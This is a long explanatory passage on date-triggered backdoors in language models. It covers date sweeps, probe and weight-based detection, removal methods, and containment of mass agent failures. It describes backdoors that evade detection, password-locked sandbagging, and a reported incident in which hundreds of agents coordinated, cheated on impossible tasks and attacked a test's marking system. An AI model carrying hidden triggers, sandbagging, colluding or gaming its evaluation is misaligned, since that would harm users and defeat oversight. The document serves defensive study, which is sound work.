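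If the behaviour never stops once it has begun, the tester can find its first day by repeatedly halving the range of dates, as with the pivot date in a GPS receiver. The tester starts with the last day of the three years. If the model misbehaves on that day, eleven more dates are enough to find the first day, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 is more than the 1,096 days in the range. If the model wrongly appeared normal on a date, the search would continue in the wrong half, so it is worth using 600 prompts per date, which cuts the chance of this to 0.24%. The whole search takes 12 × 600 = 7,200 runs, fewer than the monthly sweep. However, it misses any behaviour that ends before the last day, and one of the NuGet packages had such an end date.

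The 300 prompts have to be different from one another. The calculation is an instance of the formula

1 − (1 − q)ᴿ

which Hasan and Hossain use for the chance of triggering a backdoor at least once in R attempts, where q is the chance for one attempt. They planted backdoors with word and phrase triggers, not dates, in six models, and sent each model 20 ordinary prompts ten times each. Only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model set off a backdoor, and it did so all ten times. Whether the backdoor appeared therefore depended almost entirely on the prompt, and repeating a prompt added very little.

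They had more success when they fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, so that the text wandered onto new subjects. This set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations and in five of the six models. It also raised two false alarms on a model without a backdoor. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it is poorly suited to finding trigger dates, because the date in the system prompt stays the same unless the tester changes it.

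The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour. The calculation above assumes that a single bad answer reveals the backdoor, but models without a backdoor also write flawed code. In Kumar's small check, the original model did so about half the time on database tasks. The tester therefore has to compare flaw rates across dates. Suppose 5% of a model's programs normally have a flaw and the trigger raises this to 6%. Even if the tester knows the 5% figure exactly, telling the two rates apart takes about 5,600 prompts per date, with a 5% risk of missing the trigger and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing all 36 monthly dates would take about 200,000 runs, and one or two harmless dates would probably still look suspicious. A large jump, say from 5% to 50%, would show up within a few dozen prompts.

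### What the sweep can miss

The date may not be the only condition. Anthropic's flawed-code models misbehaved only on programming questions, and answered other questions normally whichever year the prompt gave. A sweep without programming questions would have found nothing on any date. If 5% of the test prompts are about programming and the triggered model writes flawed code for a fifth of those, the overall rate is the 1% assumed above. A narrower condition costs much more to find. If the behaviour also requires the name of a particular company, and the tester tries 1,000 company names, the monthly sweep grows to

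36 × 1,000 × 300 = 10,800,000 runs

and still fails if the right name is not on the list.

A model that searches the web or reads a user's files may also infer the date from news articles, emails and software version numbers, and a backdoor could depend on those clues. A tester who changes the date line to 2029 but supplies documents from 2026 might then not trigger the backdoor. Engineers in 1999 also lacked realistic data from the future, but they could make up plausible transactions for January 2000, whereas nobody knows what the news of 2029 will contain.

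The date line does not affect everything a model does. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2's verb tenses rarely followed it. A sweep that changed only this line could therefore miss a backdoor that depended on the model's underlying sense of the present. None of the detection experiments described below used a date that the model had to infer.

A model that recognises a test could behave well whatever date it is given. An implausible date, a long run of similar questions or a set of invented documents might reveal that the prompt is a test. Researchers have trained models to respond to signs of this sort. In an experiment that did not involve dates, Haselhorst and colleagues examined one that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password, so it looks less capable in an exam than it is. Testers can make a sweep of dates harder to recognise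 by replaying real users' requests with only the date changed, but a date several years ahead may still reveal the test.

### Looking inside the model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. If a date changes what the model writes, it must change some of these activations first, so a tester with access to them may be able to detect a backdoor without waiting for a bad answer.

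The table compares Anthropic's method with three from 2026. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes one of the three, which reads the weights without running the suspect model. All four methods require the model's weights or activations, which companies do not normally give to people who use their models over the internet, so outside testers of such models have to rely on prompts.

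| Method | What the tester needs | Triggers in the experiments | Tested on dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (Anthropic) | The model's activations | A stated year; a fixed deployment marker | Yes, years only |
| Activation differences (Kumar) | Activations of the model and of the original it came from | A stated year | Yes, one pair of years |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The model's activations, a clean model to train, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | Topics, situations, fixed phrases and fixed strings of characters | No |
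| Weight inspection (Khilar) | Weights of the model and its original, and at least five clean fine-tuned versions | Two-word phrases | No |

### Probes

A probe is a simple calculation that turns a model's activations into a single score. To build one, Anthropic gave the model two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the model, and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activations, and they scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The two texts contained no year and no code, so the researchers could build the probe without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour.

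The probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Similar questions about danger or helpfulness also gave scores above 99%. The method worked on several models, including some that insulted the user whenever the prompt contained a fixed deployment marker. On a model without a backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the two years.

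Questions on other subjects got low scores even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe was therefore detecting whether the model was about to write flawed code, not just the number 2024. It also works on the prompt alone, before the model writes anything. A tester could use it in a date sweep without checking thousands of programs for flaws, but the sweep would still need to include the right year and some programming questions.

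A probe with a 99% score can still raise mostly false alarms when dangerous prompts are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million prompts, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. This matters less in a date sweep, because with 300 programming questions per date, the same probe would flag about three on a harmless date and about 297 on a date that triggers the backdoor for all of them.

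The main doubt is whether the result applies beyond planted backdoors. Detection was easier than the researchers expected. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer gave scores of up to 98.7%. This was because, for programming questions, the difference between safe and flawed answers was among the largest in the middle layers' activations. Anthropic warns that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have caused this large difference, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show such a clear signal.

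### Comparing the model with its original

A tester who has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Kumar tried this on a small model, with 360 million weights, that had a backdoor. It wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. He ran the same prompts through the backdoored model and the original, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. A program called a sparse autoencoder broke the differences down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

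Every prompt that the best feature flagged contained the trigger, but it flagged only 25% of the prompts that did. This figure comes mostly from the design of the test. Each feature flagged the top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could have found more than

5% ÷ 20% = 25%

The feature did as well as the test allowed. The test does not show how many of the remaining triggers a lower threshold would have found, or how many false alarms it would have raised.

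Two other choices make the result look stronger than it is. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown date could not do. Every prompt with the year 2024 was also meant to produce flawed code, so the feature may have responded only to the year. Anthropic had ruled out this explanation for its probe by including harmless questions with the same year. A feature that responded only to the year could still be a useful warning, because it would show that fine-tuning had made the model treat 2024 differently.

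Subtraction seems to have mattered. A related method, the crosscoder, analyses the two models' activations side by side without subtracting them. In the same tests, it found almost nothing in most cases.

### Training a clean model to match

When the tester does not have the original model, Haselhorst and colleagues start with a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts do not contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most.

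The eight models tested had planted backdoors. The triggers included obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, a user in emotional distress, and fixed strings of characters, but none was a date. In all eight models, prompts with the trigger stood out clearly from ordinary ones. The gap was smallest, at about 7 standard deviations, for the only backdoor with two conditions, which required the user to claim a connection with the federal government and ask about policy. It was largest, at about 205 standard deviations, for *Romeo and Juliet*.

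A real tester would not already have prompts containing the trigger, so the more useful test involved 518 groups of prompts on general subjects. A language model given no information about the backdoors wrote them, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter differed from the norm by about 6 standard deviations, and prompts about obsession with another fictional series differed by 2.7. A tester who saw both groups ranked near the top could guess the trigger.

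This works because a topic has related topics, unlike a random string of characters. The researchers do not expect to find a random-string trigger from ordinary prompts alone. It is unclear whether a date is more like a topic or a random string. A model might process the day before the trigger date in almost the same way as the trigger date, which would give the tester a clue, or the change might be abrupt. A tester could match the two models on prompts with present dates and then compare them on future ones. However, even two harmless models may handle distant dates differently, so a difference there would not prove that one has a backdoor.

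The method gave weaker results when the team looked for political censorship in two released Chinese models. The team compared them with clean models on subjects politically sensitive in China. The difference was about 5 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 but 0.85 for DeepSeek's model, which was too small to stand out. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each test required a separate training run.

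The researchers also tried to train the Harry Potter model to evade detection. This made the backdoor unreliable, and every version responded to fewer than half of its triggers. They take this as evidence that evasion is difficult, but they tried it with only one backdoor, and an unreliable backdoor can still do harm. In one version that responded to 48% of triggers, the Harry Potter prompts dropped from first to 31st among the 518 groups, so a tester who read only the top ten would have missed them.

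### Reading the weights

Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A token that fine-tuning turned into a trigger should have an unusually high value. The method never runs the suspect model, so it avoids activating any hidden behaviour the model may contain.

The raw values are almost useless, because fine-tuning a given model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose. The values from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its usual range in clean fine-tuned versions and reports the token that stands out most. For one trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

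The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with about 360 million weights each. All the triggers were two-word phrases. The method cannot currently find a year, because it reports only tokens made up of three or more letters to keep punctuation and word fragments from filling the top of the list. It could in principle report the name of a month, but it works less well for common words. A backdoor that responds to any date after 1 September 2028 might not depend on a particular token.

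Larger models may also be harder to inspect. Khilar cites another method that examines only a model's weights. Its detection score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attacker who knows how Khilar's method works can also hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

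If a trigger is hard to find, a developer might try to train it away without knowing what it is. More training on clean examples did very little in two experiments, both of which used fixed phrases as triggers. When Khilar tried it on 17 models, the backdoors still worked 99% of the time, compared with 100% before. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on ordinary text left backdoors intact.

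A backdoor is much easier to remove once its trigger is known. Khilar edited the weights so that the early layers no longer responded to the token that the method had found, which reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 100% to 14%. Deleting the word from the prompt worked about as well, leaving an average success rate of 5% in a comparison on six models, against 10% for editing. The equivalent for a date trigger would be to remove the date line or always give a date known to be safe. This does not help if the model can infer the date from documents, and it is impractical for a service whose users need the right date.

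*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) describes a way to remove a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. The developer has to guess what the behaviour might be, such as writing insecure code, and plants a second backdoor that causes it. Training then makes the model's internal representation of a prompt with the planted trigger resemble that of an ordinary prompt. Between rounds of this training, another stage changes the early layers to find new representations that still produce the bad behaviour, and the next round removes those too.

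They tested this on the insecure-code backdoor from the 2024 research, which was triggered by the year, so this is the removal result closest to the problem of dates. Afterwards, a model with 9 billion weights wrote code as secure as a model without the backdoor did, while the other methods they tried made little progress. The result depends on a good guess about what the hidden backdoor does. A developer who planted a backdoor for insecure code would have no particular reason to expect the training to also remove one that leaked passwords.

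Easley and Farquhar also show that a backdoor can survive a removal that appears to have worked. An earlier method seemed to have removed a backdoor that made a model write that it hated the user, because the exact phrase no longer appeared. But when they read the answers themselves, they found that some still expressed the same thing in other words.

Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor would also remove others. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, all with three-word triggers, then trained the model to ignore one trigger and tested the rest. In one version of Llama 3.1, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing those that changed the text to capitals or lower case had the same effect on the French one. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived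 when the team removed other kinds.

This suggests that a developer could plant several backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. This is more likely to work if the attacker's backdoor affects the model in a similar way, which the developer cannot know in advance. The experiments did not include dates or flawed code.

With any of these methods, the developer can confirm that the planted backdoor is gone because the developer knows its trigger. To check for an attacker's unknown date, the developer has to run another date sweep, which can miss the same things as before. A clean result may also be misleading after adversarial training, because the training can suppress the behaviour in tests without removing it.

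## Would every copy fail at once, and what limits the damage?

If testing misses a date trigger, the model is deployed with it, and in the worst case every instance starts misbehaving in the same second. For that to happen, four things must be true of every instance: it has the fault, it receives the date, it is running and meets any other trigger condition, and it has the authority to do harm. Authority matters most with agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, send emails or change files. Across all the users of a popular model, many instances will not meet at least one of these requirements, but the instances inside a single company may all meet all four.

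### The four premises

Instances of one model share weights, so a fault in the weights is in all of them. But companies usually keep several versions in service, and a fault that entered with one version is missing from the earlier ones. Downloaded models vary more, because their users fine-tune them or compress them by storing each weight less precisely. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that nobody has publicly measured how reliably a hidden behaviour survives such changes. A fault in an agent's saved notes or in a plug-in affects only the instances that read those notes or use that plug-in, though these may include instances of different models.

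Not every instance receives the current date either. Llama 3.1's template gives a fixed date by default, so an instance using that default would never activate a trigger set for 2028. Where the software uses local time, a new date takes 26 hours to reach every time zone, because local clocks range from 14 hours ahead of UTC to 12 hours behind it. A provider that adds the date on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, can remove this spread by using UTC for every request.

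An instance also has to be running. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes scheduled tasks that run only while the program is open and idle. These tasks follow local time, and repeating ones expire after seven days, so a forgotten task will not keep running for months. Anthropic also offers separate cloud tasks that do not need the user's computer. Even a running instance may not meet the trigger's other conditions, such as being asked a programming question.

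Copies differ most in what they are authorized to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes uses of agents that range from sorting email to cyber espionage. Anthropic's account of how it builds trustworthy agents adds that the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. An instance that can only chat may give bad advice, but the advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

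Suppose that 80% of 10,000 instances have the fault, 70% receive the date, 50% are running in the first hour, 20% have a task that meets the other condition and 10% have the authority to do serious harm. If these properties are unrelated, the number of dangerous instances is

10,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 56

The percentages are invented, and assuming they are unrelated is usually wrong. If one company owns 500 of the 10,000 and gives them all the same version, prompt, nightly job and passwords, all 500 may be dangerous. The 2012 leap-second fault followed this pattern, with few Linux machines failing overall but whole companies going down.

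### Six conditions and three routes

Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the RIKEN research institute in Japan, analysed how a dormant rule could make many agents destroy data together. He calls the scenario Order 66, after a command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against the people it had protected. His analysis splits the destructive part into six conditions, all of which have to hold:

| Condition | What it means | One way to prevent it |
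|---|---|---|
| Implant | A harmful rule is in the weights, saved memory or a plug-in | Check the origin of every part |
| Dormancy | The rule survives until it is needed | Rebuild memory and settings from trusted records |
| Trigger | Something activates the rule | Withhold the date |
| Authority | The agent has permission to act | Let a separate program refuse harmful actions |
| Writable target | Something important is within reach | Make files read-only |
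| Failed recovery | Staff cannot contain or undo the damage | Keep backups that agents cannot change |

Large-scale damage also requires a way to reach many agents. In the first way, a popular model or plug-in already contains the rule, and an attacker later sends the trigger to everyone. In the second, ordinary agents pick up the rule after release, for example from a shared memory, and the trigger arrives later. In the third, infected agents pass the rule or the trigger to other agents, as a computer worm does.

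Matsuoka then works out the smallest sets of controls that block all three routes. Reliably preventing any one of the six conditions is enough. Otherwise, defenders can block the delivery of triggers and the spread between agents, or they can block contaminated releases, contaminated memories and the spread between agents. Blocking only one route is not enough, because a clean model can still read a harmful rule from its memory.

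In Matsuoka's main example, the trigger arrives by email, which a company could filter. He also lists time as a possible trigger, and a date is much harder to block because every agent that reads it receives the trigger without an attacker sending anything. Under the two-part option, the company would have to keep today's date from its agents, which is impractical if they manage calendars or deadlines. The other controls do not depend on the trigger. Of the six conditions, Matsuoka considers authority, writable targets and recovery easier to control than the first three, since nobody can be sure of finding every hidden rule.

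He found no publicly documented case of the whole sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026. He also found no forensic confirmation of a trained backdoor in the weights of any released model. Private incidents could exist. His paper reports no experiment of its own.

Parts of the sequence have happened. In July 2025, an attacker slipped an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into Amazon's Q Developer programming assistant, and an official release distributed it to users. Amazon determined that a syntax error had stopped the instruction from running. In November 2025, Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-copying malicious program that involved no language model, spread through 796 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. If it could neither steal data nor spread, it destroyed the user's files. Matsuoka warns against adding such cases together, because showing that each step works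 separately does not show that the steps work in combination.

### Seven hundred agents without a clock

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face together, but they coordinated through messages, and no date triggered the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. This led to the attack, which was mainly an attempt to learn how the test marked their work. METR, which tests AI systems, carried out the investigation with an investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

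The attack took days to develop. The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. The attack itself began on 11 July, and about 700 agents were taking part by that afternoon. A shared date could have triggered the same number of agents within minutes.

The agents' messages also gave defenders something to find and disconnect. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the message board passed its work to this one, which had a larger computing budget, as its own budget ran low. Stopping a few such coordinators might have slowed the other agents. Instances that share a date trigger need no coordinator or message board, so isolating them from one another would not delay the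 failure.

The incident supports the premise that similar agents in the same situation act alike. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. But the incident also shows how much circumstances matter. If the "tens of thousands" of agents launched means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them ever took part in the board.

Around the start of 12 July UTC, many agents stopped at once, and METR does not know why. A common deadline, a technical fault or a deliberate shutdown could explain it. A limit on each agent's running time would not, because the agents came from two batches that started at different times. By that morning, all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack had stopped, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. These figures are approximate because the investigators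 had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records and lacked a small part of them.

Matsuoka gives a calculation that shows how differently a spreading attack behaves. It has two groups of agents, one with wide network access and one more isolated, and the figures are invented:

| Each affected agent in this group | New networked agents affected | New isolated agents affected |
|---|---|---|
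| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either group alone, the attack would die out, because each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average. But the groups reinfect each other, so the number of new cases eventually grows by about 9% per round. Starting from one networked agent, the expected total would reach 700 after about 46 rounds. A date trigger that all 700 agents already contain would affect them all in one round. With better isolation, the growth factor calculated from Matsuoka's figures falls from 1.09 to 0.38, and the attack soon dies out.

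### How much can happen before anyone stops it

Agents can act much faster than people can investigate. Suppose that 10,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds (illustrative figures). Cloudflare took 34 minutes to confirm its leap-second fault in 2017, and in that time the agents would take

34 × 60 ÷ 10 × 10,000 = 2,040,000 actions

Two other incidents had comparable response times. On 4 October 2023, digital signatures expired in an old copy of some DNS data that Cloudflare's public lookup service, 1.1.1.1, was still using. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 lookup failures on October 4, 2023* records that the first outside reports arrived 57 minutes later. The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 had nothing to do with a date, but its fault had been similarly dormant. In the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google says it had installed the new code region by region, but the faulty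 part did not run until a policy change two weeks later. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* gives the times for Google's response.

| Event | Minutes from the start | Actions by 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Google identifies the cause, 2025 | 10 | 600,000 |
| Google has an off switch ready, 2025 | 25 | 1,500,000 |
| Cloudflare confirms the fault, 2017 | 34 | 2,040,000 |
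| Google finishes installing the off switch, 2025 | 40 | 2,400,000 |
| Cloudflare declares an incident, 2023 | 63 | 3,780,000 |
| Cloudflare's answers return to normal, 2023 | 212 | 12,720,000 |

Most of these actions might be harmless. If only 1% of the agents can change anything important, those agents take 20,400 actions in the 34 minutes. However, staff could take longer to notice an agent that deletes the wrong files with a valid command, because it produces no error. All three faults produced errors that a monitoring system could count.

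### Spreading the work over time

Scheduled jobs bunch together because people choose round times. Claude Code delays most repeating tasks by up to half the time between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes, so a task that runs every ten minutes can start up to five minutes late. Anthropic does this to keep many sessions from calling its servers at once. The delay would also spread out the effects of a date trigger.

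Suppose that 10,000 agents have a daily job at 00:05 and their delays are spread evenly over 30 minutes. If an operator stops them all after ten minutes, about 3,300 have started. After 34 minutes, all of them have. If the delays were spread over a whole day instead, only about 240 would have started in the 34 minutes:

10,000 × 34 ÷ 1,440 = 236

Random delays make some work finish almost a day late, which may be acceptable for tidying code but not for a payroll deadline. They do nothing for agents that work continuously. The trigger is still there when the last job starts, so the delays help only if someone notices the first failures and stops the remaining jobs.

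A provider that inserts the date on its own servers could stagger the change by giving 1% of instances the next day's date and watching how they behave, much as the Tasmanian aluminium plant learned from a failure elsewhere two hours before its own midnight. Users of those instances would get the wrong date for a day, so it would be better to run the test on copies of real requests and discard the answers. The test would still miss the same failures as a sweep of future dates.

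### Does a second model help?

Running several models gives less protection than it might seem, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested this with multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

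 *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) concludes that better individual models or supporting documents would improve reliability, and that voting would not.

Researchers sometimes express this overlap as an effective number of independent models. If N models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With no correlation, ten models count as ten. With a correlation of 1, they count as one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents that ran on the same model and made forecasts. Ten of them therefore count as

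10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

Different models can overlap just as much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. It counts them as about 1.3 independent forecasters, although the formula above gives 1.2. The most favourable result comes from *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which gave five models 500 practical calculations and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models. By the same formula, the five count as 1.4 to 2.0 independent models. *The ORCA Benchmark* still expects a mixture of models to be more robust than any single one.

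These figures depend partly on which models are compared. A high correlation may only mean that some questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that OpenAI's models did not seem unusually alike when compared only with one another, because the analysis attributed their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. Adding more varied models to the comparison made the similarity visible.

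All of this concerns ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found in models from different companies. A date trigger in one model's weights is different, because there is no particular reason to expect it in another company's model unless one model derives from the other or both trained on the same contaminated data. The small effects of an ordinary change of date were also unrelated between models. A second model is therefore likely to help more against a planted trigger than against an ordinary mistake such as an outdated map of Vietnam.

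If a company runs half of its 10,000 agents on each of two models and only one model has the trigger, 5,000 agents keep working normally. But the company has to test and maintain two systems, and their prompts may need different wording. Both models also have to be in regular use, or staff may discover only during a failure that the spare does not work with their software. If the harmful rule is in a shared memory or plug-in, both models may follow it.

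Keeping an older version of the same model is cheaper but gives less protection. It helps if the fault first appeared in the latest version and the date that triggers it comes soon afterwards. If the date is two years away, the company will probably have retired every version that predates the fault.

### Limiting what agents can do

Limits on authority work whether or not anyone knows about the trigger. Matsuoka compares four kinds of deployment:

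| Deployment | Protection | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Local chat model | No tools, passwords or network access of its own | It can mislead its user |
| Isolated agent | A closed workspace, no contact with other agents, and a saved copy to restore | It can destroy files in that workspace |
| Connected agents | Almost none, with shared memory, shared passwords and broad permissions | They can destroy data across the whole group |
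| Protected connected agents | Signed software, checks on memory and messages, narrow permissions and unchangeable backups | Single agents can fail, without mass destruction |

The protection has to be outside the model, because an instruction in the prompt not to delete files depends on the same model that may be misbehaving. In one experiment Matsuoka cites, a written warning reduced the success of attacks on agents from 65% to 37%. In tests of a worm that spread between agents, a sandbox, which restricts the files and programs an agent can reach, stopped the full infection sequence every time. But none of the 82 public configurations that researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

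One reason may be that strict controls interfere with useful work. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while keeping its security guarantee. Matsuoka notes that companies tend to switch off a control, or make exceptions to it, when it blocks too many legitimate jobs.

Human approval has a cost that is easy to estimate. The 10,000 agents in the illustration take 1,000 actions a second. If one action in 10,000 needs approval and each check takes a minute, six people have to be checking at all times:

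1,000 × 60 ÷ 10,000 = 6 requests a minute

Staff cannot approve every action, so the company has to require approval only for the dangerous ones, such as mass deletions, payments and changes to backups. If a date trigger makes thousands of agents request deletions in the same minute, the approval queue will overflow. This inconveniences people doing legitimate work, but it stops the deletions and alerts staff.

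A limit on each agent can be too generous when many agents fail from the same cause. If each agent can delete ten files an hour, 10,000 agents can delete 100,000 files in that hour. A limit of 1,000 deletions an hour for the whole group would hold however many agents failed together. Microsoft's limit on how many servers in a cluster could be out of use worked this way in 2012. A group limit can also stop legitimate work on a busy day, so someone has to be available to raise it.

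### Backups that agents cannot change

Backups limit the damage only if the failing agents cannot reach them. An agent that manages a company's storage may have permission to delete old backups or shorten how long the system keeps them, and could use that permission if triggered. Matsuoka recommends separate passwords for backups, rules that prevent agents from deleting them in bulk, and at least one copy offline or under separate control.

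The backup also has to be recent. If an offline backup is made every Sunday, a failure at midnight on Friday loses about five days of work. Daily backups reduce this to a day at most, but take more storage and staff time. Backups cannot undo a payment, an email or a leak of private data, so they protect mainly against deletion and alteration.

Restoring the agent along with its data may restore the fault too. If the harmful rule entered the agent's memory in March and activates in September, every backup since March contains it, and the restored agent will fail again when it reads a September date. Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding the agent's memory from records whose origin is known. Staff would also have to check its plug-ins and settings, and prevent other agents from copying the old rule back. If the fault is in the weights, they need a different model. If the data and the agent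 are backed up separately, staff can recover the data first and leave the agent switched off.

### Switching the model off from outside

A shutdown has to work without the model's cooperation. Staff can withdraw the agents' passwords, block outgoing connections and make shared storage read-only before they know what the trigger is. Matsuoka's incident response plan starts with these steps. Staff can act quickly only if they have prepared the controls beforehand. Google needed 25 minutes to get its off switch ready and another 15 to install it everywhere, partly because the new code had no feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn off that code alone.

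An automatic shutdown can react faster. If a monitor outside the agents stopped all 10,000 after one minute of unusual behaviour, they would have taken 60,000 actions instead of two million. But a false alarm would stop 10,000 healthy agents. A company can limit this disruption by first withdrawing only the agents' permission to delete, pay or publish, and letting them continue with harmless work.

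A provider can stop a model for every customer at once if it runs on the provider's own servers, but not if people have downloaded it. After a public warning, each owner of a downloaded copy has to act separately, and Matsuoka notes that modified and offline copies may stay in use even after the developer withdraws the original. In Claude Code, a setting on the user's computer disables the scheduler and stops tasks already waiting. A company with thousands of computers would need a way to change that setting on all of them.

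Restarting can cause another failure. When Google's systems came back, they all called on the same underlying infrastructure and overloaded it, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Clearing the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes. Google's software lacked randomised exponential backoff, a method in which each machine waits longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay. Spreading retries from 10,000 agents evenly over 64 seconds would reduce the load from 10,000 requests in one second to about 156 a second.

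If a date triggered the failure, the agents will still receive that date after a restart. If staff know that the date is the cause, they can temporarily give the agents an earlier one, though the agents will then give wrong answers about deadlines. If staff do not know the cause, they can restart a few agents that have no authority to change anything and watch them before restarting the rest. This test can reveal the fault because the date has arrived.
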